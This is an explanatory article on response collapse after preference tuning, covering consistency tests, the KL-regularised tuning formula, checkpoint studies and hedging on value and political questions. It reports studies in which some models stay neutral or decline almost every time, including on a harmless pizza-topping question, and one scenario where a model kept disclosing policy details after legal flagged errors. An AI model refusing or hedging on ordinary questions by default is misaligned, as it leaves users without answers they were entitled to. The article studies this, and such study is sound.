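# Apparent consistency from response collapse after preference tuning

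## What a consistency test measures and how a fixed answer passes it

Researchers often use a consistency test to find out whether a large language model holds stable moral or political views. They ask the model one question in several wordings and count how often the answer stays the same. In response collapse, a model's answers lose variety, so it gives the same answer, or one of a few, to questions with different content. A collapsed model passes a consistency test easily because its answer hardly depends on the question. A main suspected cause of collapse is preference tuning, a late stage of training that moves a model towards answers people like.

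### The medicine dilemma

A law-abiding person is unlikely to smuggle an illegal medicine for a stranger but might well do it for their own child. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, use this case to show how one fact can change a moral judgment while the law and the illness stay the same. Suppose a researcher gives two models the stranger's case in three wordings, then replaces the stranger with the person's own child.

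| Question | Model that weighs the case | Model with a fixed answer |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger is gravely ill, and the only medicine that would help is illegal here. Should you smuggle it in? | No | It depends |
| Would it be wrong to smuggle in a banned medicine, the one thing that could help a gravely ill stranger? | Yes, it would be wrong | It depends |
| Choose one: (A) smuggle an illegal medicine to a gravely ill stranger whom nothing else can help; (B) obey the law. | B | It depends |
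| Your child is gravely ill, and the only medicine that would help is illegal here. Should you smuggle it in? | Yes | It depends |

Both models are perfectly consistent on the three questions about the stranger. The weighing model replies "no", "yes" and "B", but all three replies express the same verdict, and the test compares verdicts. Only the question about the child distinguishes the two models.

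A fixed answer such as "Obey the law" would pass the test as well as a hedge does. A bare "no" would fail, because the second question reverses what "no" means. "It depends" can be a reasonable answer, and a careful adviser might give it too, but would then say what it depends on. Once the question supplies that fact, the adviser's answer changes, while the fixed answer is still "it depends".

The three questions about the stranger are variants, which are versions of a question that ask the same thing but differ in wording, framing, format or option order. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, made some of their variants by telling a language model to change exactly one morally irrelevant detail of a story, such as the weather or the time of day, and to leave relationships, intentions and outcomes unchanged. A model that gives the same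 answer to every variant has framing invariance. A consistency score is any number that rises as the answers to the variants agree more, and the flip rate is the share of comparisons in which the answer changes between two versions.

The question about the child and the first question about the stranger form a contrast pair, two nearly identical cases that differ in one fact that should matter to the verdict. Content sensitivity means changing the answer when such a fact changes.

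People disagree about which facts should matter. Someone who thinks a stranger's life counts for as much as a daughter's will give the same verdict on smuggling medicine for either, and so will a strict legalist, who refuses in both cases. Neither has collapsed to a fixed answer. The legalist still responds to other facts, and would drop the objection if the medicine were no longer banned. A good contrast pair therefore changes a fact that matters on any reasonable view.

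Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, built facts of this kind into three simulated jobs for AI agents. In one, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a leak. Its instructions are to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will do harm. Waiting and intervening are both defensible until the researchers add that a manager has approved the intervention, or that immediate action is no longer needed. Once either fact is added, everyone with a stake agrees on what to do.

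### Four ways to respond to wording and content

Libert and colleagues hold that a coherent policy should keep its verdicts while the morally relevant features stay the same and respond when those features change. A model can meet both requirements, only the first, only the second, or neither.

| | Answer stays the same when only the wording changes | Answer changes when only the wording changes |
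|---|---|---|
| **Answer changes when a relevant fact changes** | Genuine invariance | Oversensitivity to everything |
| **Answer stays the same when a relevant fact changes** | Response collapse | Reaction to wording alone |

A consistency test measures whether a model's answer stays the same when the prompt changes in ways that shouldn't affect it. It doesn't measure whether the answer changes when it should, so genuine invariance and response collapse get the same score.

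The agent simulations contain examples close to each cell. In the leak scenario, several models showed genuine invariance. They kept to one course of action however severe the leak became, and still chose correctly when an added fact settled the matter. In another scenario, a customer asks a financial firm's assistant about its data policy, and the assistant must either answer directly or send a link. GPT-5.4 followed the settling fact every time, but its verdicts on the unsettled version changed with the paraphrase, which counts as oversensitivity. Llama 3.3 came nearest to reacting to wording alone. Its verdicts on the unsettled version also changed with the paraphrase and were split almost evenly overall, and it often missed the settling fact.

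Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the policy details in that scenario almost every time, regardless of the paraphrase or how sensitive the data was. In some transcripts it kept disclosing them after the legal team had reported errors in the internal documents and the customer had asked to read the policy online. The model looks collapsed on this scenario alone, but its answers varied widely in a third scenario about selling an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, where it recommended the sale in 96% of runs at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. Giving the same answer throughout one scenario is therefore weak evidence of collapse, which should be judged by the pattern across many questions.

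Many studies fill in only half of the table. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports a wording test with ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios and a binary verdict on each scenario. Five frontier model families gave matching verdicts on nine or ten pairs, with or without extended reasoning. Ten pairs is a very small sample (the confidence intervals run to about 20 points either way), but the larger problem is that a program that always returned the same verdict would have matched on all ten. Only one of the five families matched on all ten in both modes.

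Sauter and Schirmer tested whether models change their answers when a morally relevant detail changes. They added a single morally loaded change to each of 302 dilemmas, for example turning a group of kidnapped hostages into "your family". They averaged each model's answers over three equivalent question forms, both option orders and ten repetitions, so that wording effects would largely cancel out. Across 22 models, most of these changes made the rule-breaking action 5 to 15 percentage points more likely. That is evidence against total collapse, at least in these models. They acknowledge, however, that they ran no control with morally irrelevant edits, so it is unknown how far an irrelevant edit of the same size would have moved the answers. Still, the shifts were almost all in one direction, which random variation would not produce.

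### The stages of training

Developers build a chat model in stages. They first train a base model, which learns only to predict text. Given the medicine question, it may continue with an answer, another question or part of a forum argument. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with suitable responses until it reliably answers what people ask.

Preference tuning further trains a language model to give answers that people, or a model standing in for them, prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and a separate reward model learns from their choices to score any answer. The language model then generates answers and shifts towards those that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on the compared answers, making the preferred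 one more probable relative to the rejected one. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, treat the two methods as different ways of optimizing the same objective, which the next section covers.

### Three things called collapse

Researchers use "collapse" for several effects of this training, and only one of them defeats a consistency test.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Within-prompt concentration means that repeated samples of one prompt nearly always give the same answer. Entropy measures how spread out the answers are, and it is zero when the answer is always the same. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) drew 16 answers per prompt from the open Olmo 3 models at each stage of training. On school-level maths problems, the 16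 answers from the fully tuned models amounted to about 1.3 answers with distinct meanings. Few users will miss the variety, because the version tuned for reasoning answered correctly on 93% of attempts, compared with 56% for the base model.

Concentration can also be the right result on uncertain questions. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an assistant that is 90% sure the answer to a question is "yes". It does better to reply "probably" every time than to reply "yes" nine times in ten and "no" the tenth. Concentration becomes a problem when the assistant replies "probably" to one question after another.

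The second effect is framing invariance, defined above as giving the same answer across wordings. Concentration does not guarantee it. Libert and colleagues ran each paraphrase of their unsettled scenarios 100 times at each level of stakes. At one level, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of taking the action differed by 99 percentage points between two paraphrases. It almost always took the action under one wording and almost never under the other, so its answers were concentrated on each prompt but not invariant to framing.

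A model's answers can also vary when the prompt stays the same. In the data-policy scenario, most of the nine models had disclosure rates near 50%, so two runs of the same prompt gave opposite verdicts about half the time. This rate of disagreement between repeated runs is the noise floor. With a noise floor that high, a 50% flip rate between two paraphrases would not be evidence that wording affects the answer.

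Response collapse means giving the same answer, or the same few answers, to questions with different content. In conference slides comparing RLHF with supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses), Kirk and Mediratta distinguish it from concentration by measuring diversity both among many outputs for one input and among outputs for different inputs. RLHF scored lower on both measures. They studied text in general, so their results do not show that moral verdicts collapse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' outputs vary more than the target data, so narrowing is not guaranteed.

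A person with a settled view about smuggling gives the same answer on different days and however a pollster phrases the question. Real conviction therefore produces both concentration and framing invariance. Response collapse produces them too, but a collapsed model also repeats its answer on other questions, whereas the person says something different about assisted dying or rent control. A consistency test cannot detect this difference because it compares answers only within one question.

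A single default answer need not be a fault. Dierking and colleagues use "default collapse" for a model whose ordinary answers concentrate on one perspective, and they treat whether the model can still adapt as a separate question. Their example is an assistant that suggests recipes with meat or dairy until it learns that the user is vegan. This default is narrow but harmless, because a relevant fact overrides it. A model with response collapse gives the same answer even after it receives the relevant fact. The answer it keeps returning to is its fallback answer, which may be a hedge, a refusal, the majority view, a rule or simply option A.

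In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. They then added distracting stories, irrelevant details or unrelated chat histories and measured how similar the new lists were to the old. They acknowledge that invariance is necessary but not sufficient, since a model producing generic, template-like lists would pass the test perfectly.

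Their procedure nevertheless includes a partial safeguard. They also measured how similar each model's lists were for unrelated cases, and required its invariance score to be higher. A model that used one template for everything would score 1 on unrelated cases, so its invariance score could not be higher. The eight models scored between 0.57 and 0.69 on unrelated cases and between 0.80 and 0.86 on the invariance test, so the models' consistency on this task did not come from using a single template.

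### Why the difference matters

People read a high consistency score as a sign that a model holds values. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) lists some who depend on that reading: users seeking advice, institutions that use models to advise or evaluate, and researchers trying to elicit a model's "values". All of them assume that the stance they see reflects a stable judgment about the situation. A consistency test detects answers that change with the wording, but it also gives a reassuringly high score to a model that has one answer for everything. A developer choosing between two versions of a model by this score could therefore pick the one whose answers depend less on the case.

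Consistency can also improve without better judgment, even when responses have not collapsed. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, rewarded a small model for arguing moral dilemmas well. Afterwards, reversing the order of the options flipped its verdict on 6.6% of ambiguous dilemmas, down from 14.3%. The model also hedged less and recognised ambiguity slightly more often, so a habit of answering "it depends" cannot explain the improved consistency. Yet its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

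## How preference tuning narrows a model's answers

People who compare a model's answers often disagree about which one is better. Preference tuning can make the model almost always give the answer that only a modest majority prefers. This can happen even when the training works as designed, because it results from the quantity that the training maximises.

### From comparisons to a tuned model

Raters compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns from their choices to give each answer y a score r(y), its reward. Standard RLHF links the two with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of winning a comparison depends on the gap between the rewards:

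P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B, this equation holds when r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The gap would be the same if every rater were undecided and chose A six times in ten. We therefore can't tell from the rewards whether the 40% firmly prefer B or were guessing.

The next step changes the language model itself. The training looks for new answer probabilities p(y) that maximise

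(average reward under p) − β × D(p, p₀)

Here p₀(y) is the probability of answer y in the starting model, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) over the new model's answers. It is zero when the model has not changed and grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Developers choose β, a positive number that sets how strongly training penalizes that movement.

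Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show why the penalty matters. Suppose 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% the other, and the reward model captures this split perfectly. Without a penalty, a model earns the highest average reward by always giving the answer that 51% prefer.

With the penalty, the best solution is a compromise. At that point, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total, so r(y) − β ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) must have the same value for every answer. Solving for p(y) gives

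p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of the same product over all possible answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the exponential of its reward divided by β.

With the 60/40 split, the reward gap between A and B is 0.41. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and β = 1, this gap makes A 1.5 times as likely as B, so the tuned model matches the raters' 60/40 split. With β = 0.1, dividing the gap by β gives 4.1, which makes A about 58 times as likely as B. The tuned model then gives A about 98% of the time, even though 40% of raters favor B.

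The difference comes from the penalty, which is β times the divergence. Moving from 50/50 to 98/2 raises the average reward by about 0.20 and produces a divergence of about 0.61. The penalty is therefore about 0.06 when β is 0.1, which is less than the gain in reward, and about 0.61 when β is 1, which is more.

The starting model matters as much as β. This table gives the tuned model's share for the answer that 60% of raters prefer, according to the formula:

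| Share in the starting model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 86% |

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that commonly used settings, including a weak penalty, tend to aim training at a single peak. On their account, training narrows a model's answers when it succeeds. At β = 0.001, they add, the target is effectively one answer. Comparing two developers' values of β would also require knowing the scale of their rewards, because dividing every reward by ten has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying β by ten.

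DPO has the same optimum. It rearranges the formula to express the reward in terms of p and p₀, then substitutes that expression into the Bradley-Terry equation. If 60% of the comparisons favour A, an ideal DPO run that starts from an even split with β = 0.1 also ends near 98/2.

Training usually stops before it reaches the optimum, so real models should be less extreme than the formula predicts, but they shift in the same direction. Surveys in which models give the majority opinion are consistent with this shift.

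### A lopsided starting model

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for a loss of minority views that they trace to the starting model, not to a small β. With β at 1, raters' preferences barely change the output of a model that starts out giving one answer 99% of the time. If raters favour that answer 60/40, the tuned model gives it 99.3% of the time. If they favour the other answer 60/40, the tuned model still gives that one only about 1.5% of the time.

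They drew pairs of answers from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, to see whether starting models are this lopsided. Within most pairs, the model's relative probability for one answer was close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length explains part of this. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, so a long answer is usually far less probable than a short one.

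That explanation limits what we can conclude about opinions from the experiment. A model can say "no" in thousands of ways, and the probability that it answers "no" is the sum of the probabilities of all of them. One text that says "yes" can therefore be much more likely than one that says "no", even when the two answers are equally likely overall.

The same study also tested a different penalty, under which an optimally tuned model would split between answers in the same proportions as the reward model. Compared with standard RLHF, this penalty reduced the mismatch between the tuned models' preferences and the reward model's by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B. The comparisons and the reward model stayed the same, so the objective caused at least that part of the mismatch.

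Raters and reward models can add to the imbalance by favouring typical answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that annotators tend to prefer answers that are more probable under the base model, even when the answers are equally correct. A typical answer then benefits from both its high p₀ and its higher reward. If it starts at 70% and raters prefer it 60/40, it ends at 78% with β = 1 and at more than 99% with β = 0.1. A perfectly accurate reward model would not help, because it would reproduce the raters' preference for typical answers.

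### One winner among equally good answers

Reinforcement learning can also favour one answer when several earn the same reward. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to maximising average reward with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. In their idealised model of training, the push on each answer equals its current probability times its advantage (its reward minus the current average reward).

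Suppose two good answers each earn a reward of 1 and have probabilities of 50% and 30%, while a useless answer earns 0 and has the remaining 20%. The average reward is 0.8, so both good answers have an advantage of 0.2. Multiplying each answer's probability by its advantage gives pushes of 0.10 and 0.06. The more common answer therefore gains probability faster than its equally good rival, which makes its next push larger relative to the rival's. If all three answers were equally good, every advantage would be zero and the probabilities would not change, so this effect depends on there being a worse answer that the model still sometimes gives.

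GX-Chen and colleagues reach a different result for equal rewards because they study the optimum with the KL penalty included. At that optimum, two answers with the same reward keep the ratio they had in the starting model, such as 50 to 30, whatever the value of β. Sinha and colleagues reply in effect that the penalty only opposes a pressure that is always present, and that developers must tune the penalty carefully.

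Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, provides a partial test of the drift that Sinha and colleagues describe. Some of its models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, without supervised tuning or DPO. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, averaged over 15 kinds of task, and found that these models kept 93% of the base model's variety. The drift may be real, but it did not cause a general collapse within an ordinary amount of training.

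Narrowing was much stronger on some tasks. In the Olmo 3 model tuned for direct answers, the reinforcement learning stage alone removed 37% of the base model's variety on school-level maths, where one solution method tends to dominate.

Other work on tasks with checkable answers also found narrowing. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 maths questions, rewarding each correct solution. They sampled 256 responses per question before and after training, and entropy consistently fell. The smaller model's accuracy on new questions rose from 62.6% to 74.8%.

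Among the questions that the smaller model had solved in only one to four of its 256 attempts, about a sixth had no correct attempts after training. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that if all eight sampled responses to a hard question are wrong, the question contributes nothing to the update, so easier questions determine how the model changes. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also report that this kind of training often improves a model's first attempt while lowering the chance that any of several attempts succeeds.

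These rewards do not depend on any rater's opinion, so lower entropy after training is not by itself evidence that a model has absorbed a majority view.

### Models that can describe a spread of answers but not produce one

Researchers sometimes use a language model in place of survey respondents, treating each reply as one person's answer. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested whether repeated replies vary as much as this use requires. They told GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to answer at random according to stated probabilities, and made 200 separate calls for each set of probabilities.

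When the model was told to give A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it gave A in all 200 calls. When it was told to choose evenly among the numbers 1 to 5, it gave the same number in 94% of calls. Across the six targets that called for more than one answer, the most common answer made up 98.7% of calls on average.

The model could nevertheless give nearly the right spread of answers in a single call. On a panel of five such tasks, Jang and colleagues measured the total variation distance between the model's answers and the target, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. Sampling one answer per call gave a mean distance of 0.52. Requesting a list of 20 answers, or the probabilities themselves, in one call gave 0.03. Prompts that warned the model about its bias or gave it a sampling procedure left the distance at 0.43 or more.

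Models newer than GPT-4o showed a similar pattern on a simpler task. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three other tuned models each gave one number disproportionately often.

Jang and colleagues then tested the model on opinions using OpinionQA, a collection of questions from Pew Research Center surveys with known public answers. The prompt gave the model a persona, a short description of a respondent's race, sex, age, education, income and party. The researchers combined 20 questions with five personas and repeated each of the 100 combinations 50 times. The model gave the same answer all 50 times in 57 of the combinations, and gave one answer more than 90% of the time in 80 of them.

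A real respondent would also repeat an answer, so repetition is a fault only if the persona stands for everyone who fits the description. The study's survey comparison depends on that assumption, and people who share six traits still disagree. Over all 100 questions, answers from 100 personas were 0.46 away from the public's, while asking once for the whole distribution gave a result within 0.22. Using the traits of the actual Pew respondents did not close the gap.

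### One-word answers from 105 models

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) measured narrowing by giving 105 models 96 short requests for a single word, such as "Name a tree", and repeating each request eight times. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers to the tree request, though any familiar tree would have been acceptable. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total. When asked to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

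People give more varied answers than models to requests of this kind. Parikh compared 20 of the categories with older studies in which people listed examples, counting only each person's first. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' responses and 36% of the people's, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. The comparison is approximate because the people were American undergraduates from around 2004 and their task was a little different. A broader group would probably have given more varied answers.

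The length limit did not create the pattern. When Parikh dropped the one-word instruction, "oak" was still the most common tree, at 95%. Word frequency does not explain it either. If a model chose among the same answers in proportion to how common the words are, the most common answer would have a mean share of 12%, but he observed 63%.

The census pools models, so a high share for one answer can mean that each model repeats itself or that different models tend to give the same answer. Both happened, to very different degrees. DeepSeek V3-0324, for example, gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, while its successor V3.2 did so in only 7. Developers produced V3.2 by training the earlier model further, without a new pretraining run. Training after pretraining can therefore widen a model's range of answers as well as narrow it, depending on how it is done.

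### Where in training the narrowing happens

Some open model families publish a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each stage of training. Several studies have used these checkpoints to find where the narrowing occurs. The table shows measurements from three of these studies after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

| Models and measure | Base | After supervised tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
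|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, reasoning version: variety of meaning as a share of base (Karouzos and colleagues) | 100% | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 7B, direct-answer version: same measure | 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| OLMo 2 7B: distance from the target spread, where higher is worse (Jang and colleagues) | 0.236 | 0.321 | 0.411 | 0.442 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B: entropy of one-word answers, in bits (Parikh) | 3.19 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
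| Tülu 3 8B: same measure | 3.92 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 3.00 |

Supervised tuning accounts for more than half of the total change in every row except OLMo 2, where DPO contributes slightly more. Part of that drop is an artefact, because Parikh sampled the base models as plain text completions and some of their variety came from failing to answer the question. Jang and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the base models worked examples to imitate.

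The data used for supervised tuning seem to matter more than the method. Karouzos and colleagues compared two versions of Olmo 3 that went through the same three stages with different data. The reasoning version learned from the outputs of only two other models and lost most of its variety during supervised tuning. The direct-answer version learned from a wider range of sources and lost more later, under DPO. The two versions are not independent, though, because the direct-answer version started from the reasoning version's supervised checkpoint and regained some variety from there.

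Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, also attribute the loss of variety to the data, because supervised tuning trains a model to imitate examples that vary much less than its pretraining text. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that, with enough training, the variety of a model's answers moves towards that of its examples, whether it starts higher or lower. Supervised tuning therefore narrows answers only when the examples are less varied than the model's own answers.

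The Olmo 3 result most relevant to moral and political questions comes from PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested topics. On PRISM, the reasoning version lost 78% of the base model's variety, compared with an average of 62% across all tasks, but its answers still contradicted one another. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining contradictions reflected several points of view or incoherence. The direct-answer version's answers became more alike in both meaning and stance.

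Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When the same study counted only correct outputs, 83% of the narrowing remained on a test of following formatting instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of programming problems.

Later stages of tuning mostly sharpen the spread of answers that supervised tuning has selected. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, asked OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 models for random choices such as a digit or a die roll. They used 100 differently worded openings, from playful to formal, and collected 2,000 answers for each. In the base models, each opening produced its own spread of answers. After supervised tuning, all 100 produced nearly the same spread. It closely matched one that a single opening had produced in the base model. DPO and reinforcement learning then moved more probability onto the peaks of that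 shared spread.

This is close to what the tuning formula predicts. The formula multiplies the supervised model's p₀ by a reward factor, so an answer that supervised tuning has almost eliminated needs a very large reward to return. Samanta and colleagues found one exception among their 15 tasks. When the task was choosing a number from 1 to 500, probability did not concentrate on the earlier peaks.

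Parikh's findings suggest that supervised tuning often strengthens existing preferences. The base models already ranked the field's favourite answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. In OLMo 3.1 32B, supervised tuning put more probability on the favourite without raising that share. By contrast, the base model never produced "serendipity" in 199 valid attempts, but supervised tuning made it the most common word at 14%, and the later stages cut it to 2%.

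Three further results from Jang and colleagues link the narrowing to instruction training. Mistral-7B-v0.3, whose public description mentions no RLHF, became a worse sampler after instruction training, and its distance from the target rose from 0.20 to 0.45. They also added the weight difference between a base model and its tuned version to the base model in increasing amounts, keeping the prompt fixed. The distance from the target rose as they added more, even 25% beyond the released model. Training Qwen2.5 on large amounts of additional text and code did not have this effect.

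It is unclear how much preference tuning contributes to the narrowing in commercial models, whose developers seldom release intermediate checkpoints. Parikh notes that an earlier study by Liu, using a different measure, found that the narrowing occurred at preference optimisation. Each published stage also builds on the one before, so comparing stages shows how much variety disappears at each step in a given order, not what each method would do alone.

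### Narrow answers that still follow the question

The tuning formula applies to one prompt at a time and explains why repeated samples of the same prompt converge. A model that gives the same answer to nearly every prompt will show this convergence, but so can a model whose answer changes from one prompt to the next.

In Parikh's 2026 census, models answered "oak" for a tree and "hammer" for a tool, each 95% of the time. In a 2026 test, Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for 70% A and 30% B, and it answered A every time. When they reversed the percentages, it answered B every time. GPT-4o did not produce the requested spread either time, but its answer changed with the request.

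Narrow answers can also change with the wording of a question. In the opinion experiment, Jang and colleagues varied the option order, the phrasing and the position of the persona from call to call. The same persona's answers became much more varied, with entropy rising by 0.42 nats (units of entropy based on natural logarithms), because the model gave one answer to each version of a question but sometimes gave different answers to different versions. Changes to spacing, punctuation and the prompt's opening words raised entropy by only 0.003 nats.

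Response collapse also requires the same answer to win on many questions, and the formula shows how this could happen. Suppose the starting model answers a moral question with "yes", "no" and "it depends" equally often, and 55% of raters prefer "it depends" to either firm answer, perhaps because it offends nobody. The tuned model will then answer "it depends" 79% of the time with β = 0.1, and about 96% with β = 0.05. If raters have the same mild preference on every question, the model will give that answer to nearly all of them.

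Now suppose someone adds a fact that settles the case, and 70% of raters prefer "no" to the hedge. If the reward model's scores reflect this preference, the tuned model answers "no" more than 99% of the time, even with β = 0.1. If the scores stay the same as before, the tuned model continues to hedge. Whether a narrow model has also collapsed across questions therefore depends on whether the rewards and the starting model respond to the facts of each case. The strength of the penalty can't determine this, because β is the same in both cases.

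## The hedged, majority and default answers that models fall back on

A fallback answer has to suit many questions. "It depends" can answer almost any moral question, and "people disagree about this" can answer almost any political one. A multiple-choice survey may offer neither reply, but a model can still assign every respondent the most popular answer. It matters how common these habits are and how models answer when a researcher removes the usual reply.

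### Neutral answers to questions about values

Many tests of a model's values make it choose between two options, which hides any tendency to stay neutral. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 language models which of two values, such as privacy and security, should generally take priority when they conflict. The questions covered every pairing of 16 values in five wordings. Besides picking either value, a model could say that both deserve equal weight, or that it depends or it could not decide.

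The models chose the neutral options between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. Qwen-3-8B mostly answered "it depends", while Gemma-3-4B gave the two sides equal weight in about 70% of cases.

These rates are weak evidence of collapse, because the questions contain almost no facts. Someone who has to rank privacy against security in general could reasonably ask whose privacy is at stake and what the threat is. The same study gave the models 3,000 dilemmas that supply such facts. In each, the model plays an AI system, such as one that monitors a clinical trial, and must choose between two actions. The Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models mostly chose an action, while variants of Mistral-3-8B stayed neutral in nearly all of the dilemmas.

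The dilemmas deliberately balance the two sides, so a neutral answer to any one of them is defensible. Neutral answers to nearly all of them are much harder to defend, and are what one would expect from a collapsed model. Option order could also explain them, though. "Equal" was always the third option and "depends" always the fourth, so a model that tends to choose the last option would appear to hedge. Shuffling the four options would distinguish hedging from a preference for the last option.

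### What a forced choice reveals and what it invents

Mahajan and colleagues then ranked the 16 values twice for each model, once from its answers about abstract values and once from its choices in the dilemmas. They measured how well the two rankings agreed using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

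When both tests forced a choice, Llama-3.1-405B's rankings of values on the two tests agreed only weakly, at about 0.2. Agreement rose to about 0.7 when the model could stay neutral on the abstract questions but still had to choose in the dilemmas. The ranking from the abstract questions then included only comparisons where the model gave a preference without being forced to, and those preferences predicted its choices in the dilemmas.

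Llama-3.1-405B often declined to state a preference among the values but did have preferences, so a model that hedges can still have fairly orderly priorities. But forcing a choice in the abstract test added answers that made the ranking worse. On pairs where the model would otherwise have said "it depends", its forced answer revealed little about how it would choose later. A researcher who saw only the forced answers could have mistaken them for convictions.

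When both tests allowed neutral answers, agreement dropped to around zero or below for many models. Too few decisive choices remained in the dilemmas to rank 16 values reliably. The comparison also excludes any model that was neutral more than 99% of the time, so it can't show whether the most evasive models have underlying priorities.

The rankings that models volunteer also do not work like rules that the models apply. The researchers put each model's own ranking into its instructions and told it to always favour the higher-ranked value. A few small models then followed their ranking slightly more closely, but many, including the Claude models, followed it less closely.

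### Declining to answer political questions

A political test with no option to decline treats every response as a position. To avoid this, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, separately modelled whether a language model answers and which way it leans. They collected open-ended responses to 105 statements on economic and social policy, and a second language model sorted the responses into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

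Their statistics come from item response theory, which psychologists use to score exams whose questions differ in difficulty. For each statement, the first stage estimates

P(decline) = exp(a(θ − b)) / (1 + exp(a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's general tendency to decline, which is the same for every statement. The number b is the value of θ at which a model declines the statement half the time, and the number a sets how steeply the chance of declining rises around that point. A second stage uses only the responses that expressed agreement or disagreement to place the model between left and right.

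ChatGPT 3.5 declined to answer 92.55% of the time, and the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct declined 55.02% of the time. After further training on American liberal or conservative material, versions of both models declined between 0.42% and 12.56% of the time. The original models could evidently have answered, but we can't tell from the retrained versions what the originals would have said, because the new training also taught the models which side to take.

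Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models are less partisan than earlier studies claimed. For ChatGPT 3.5, that conclusion is based on about 7% of its responses. The work was a pilot on models that developers have since replaced, so its lasting contribution is to distinguish declining to answer from leaning politically.

Newer systems also often decline to take a position on some topics. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six of them. In most conversations, the user first revealed a view through small talk. The user then asked a direct question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models judged each reply, counting it as a refusal if it set out both sides and endorsed neither, and as a position if it offered "both sides have real merit" as the system's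 own view.

The table gives the share of replies that were refusals in this sense. The pizza column covers only the first reply to the question.

| System | Abortion | Climate change | Nazism | Pineapple on pizza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 0% | 1% | 58% |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
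| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 16% | 0% | 27% |

Gemma declined all 900 times it was asked about abortion but condemned Nazism every time. None of the six systems gives the same reply on every topic, and most hedge on abortion but not on other topics.

The pizza question was meant as a harmless control, but Mistral declined to take a side more than half the time. When the user had expressed no preference beforehand, Mistral, DeepSeek and Gemma declined in 89% to 97% of first replies. The two judges often disagreed about those replies, and Timoneda bases no claims on them. If the figures are roughly right, these three systems treat a question of taste much as they treat abortion, and any request for an opinion sets off the hedge.

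### Positions that appear when the hedge gives way

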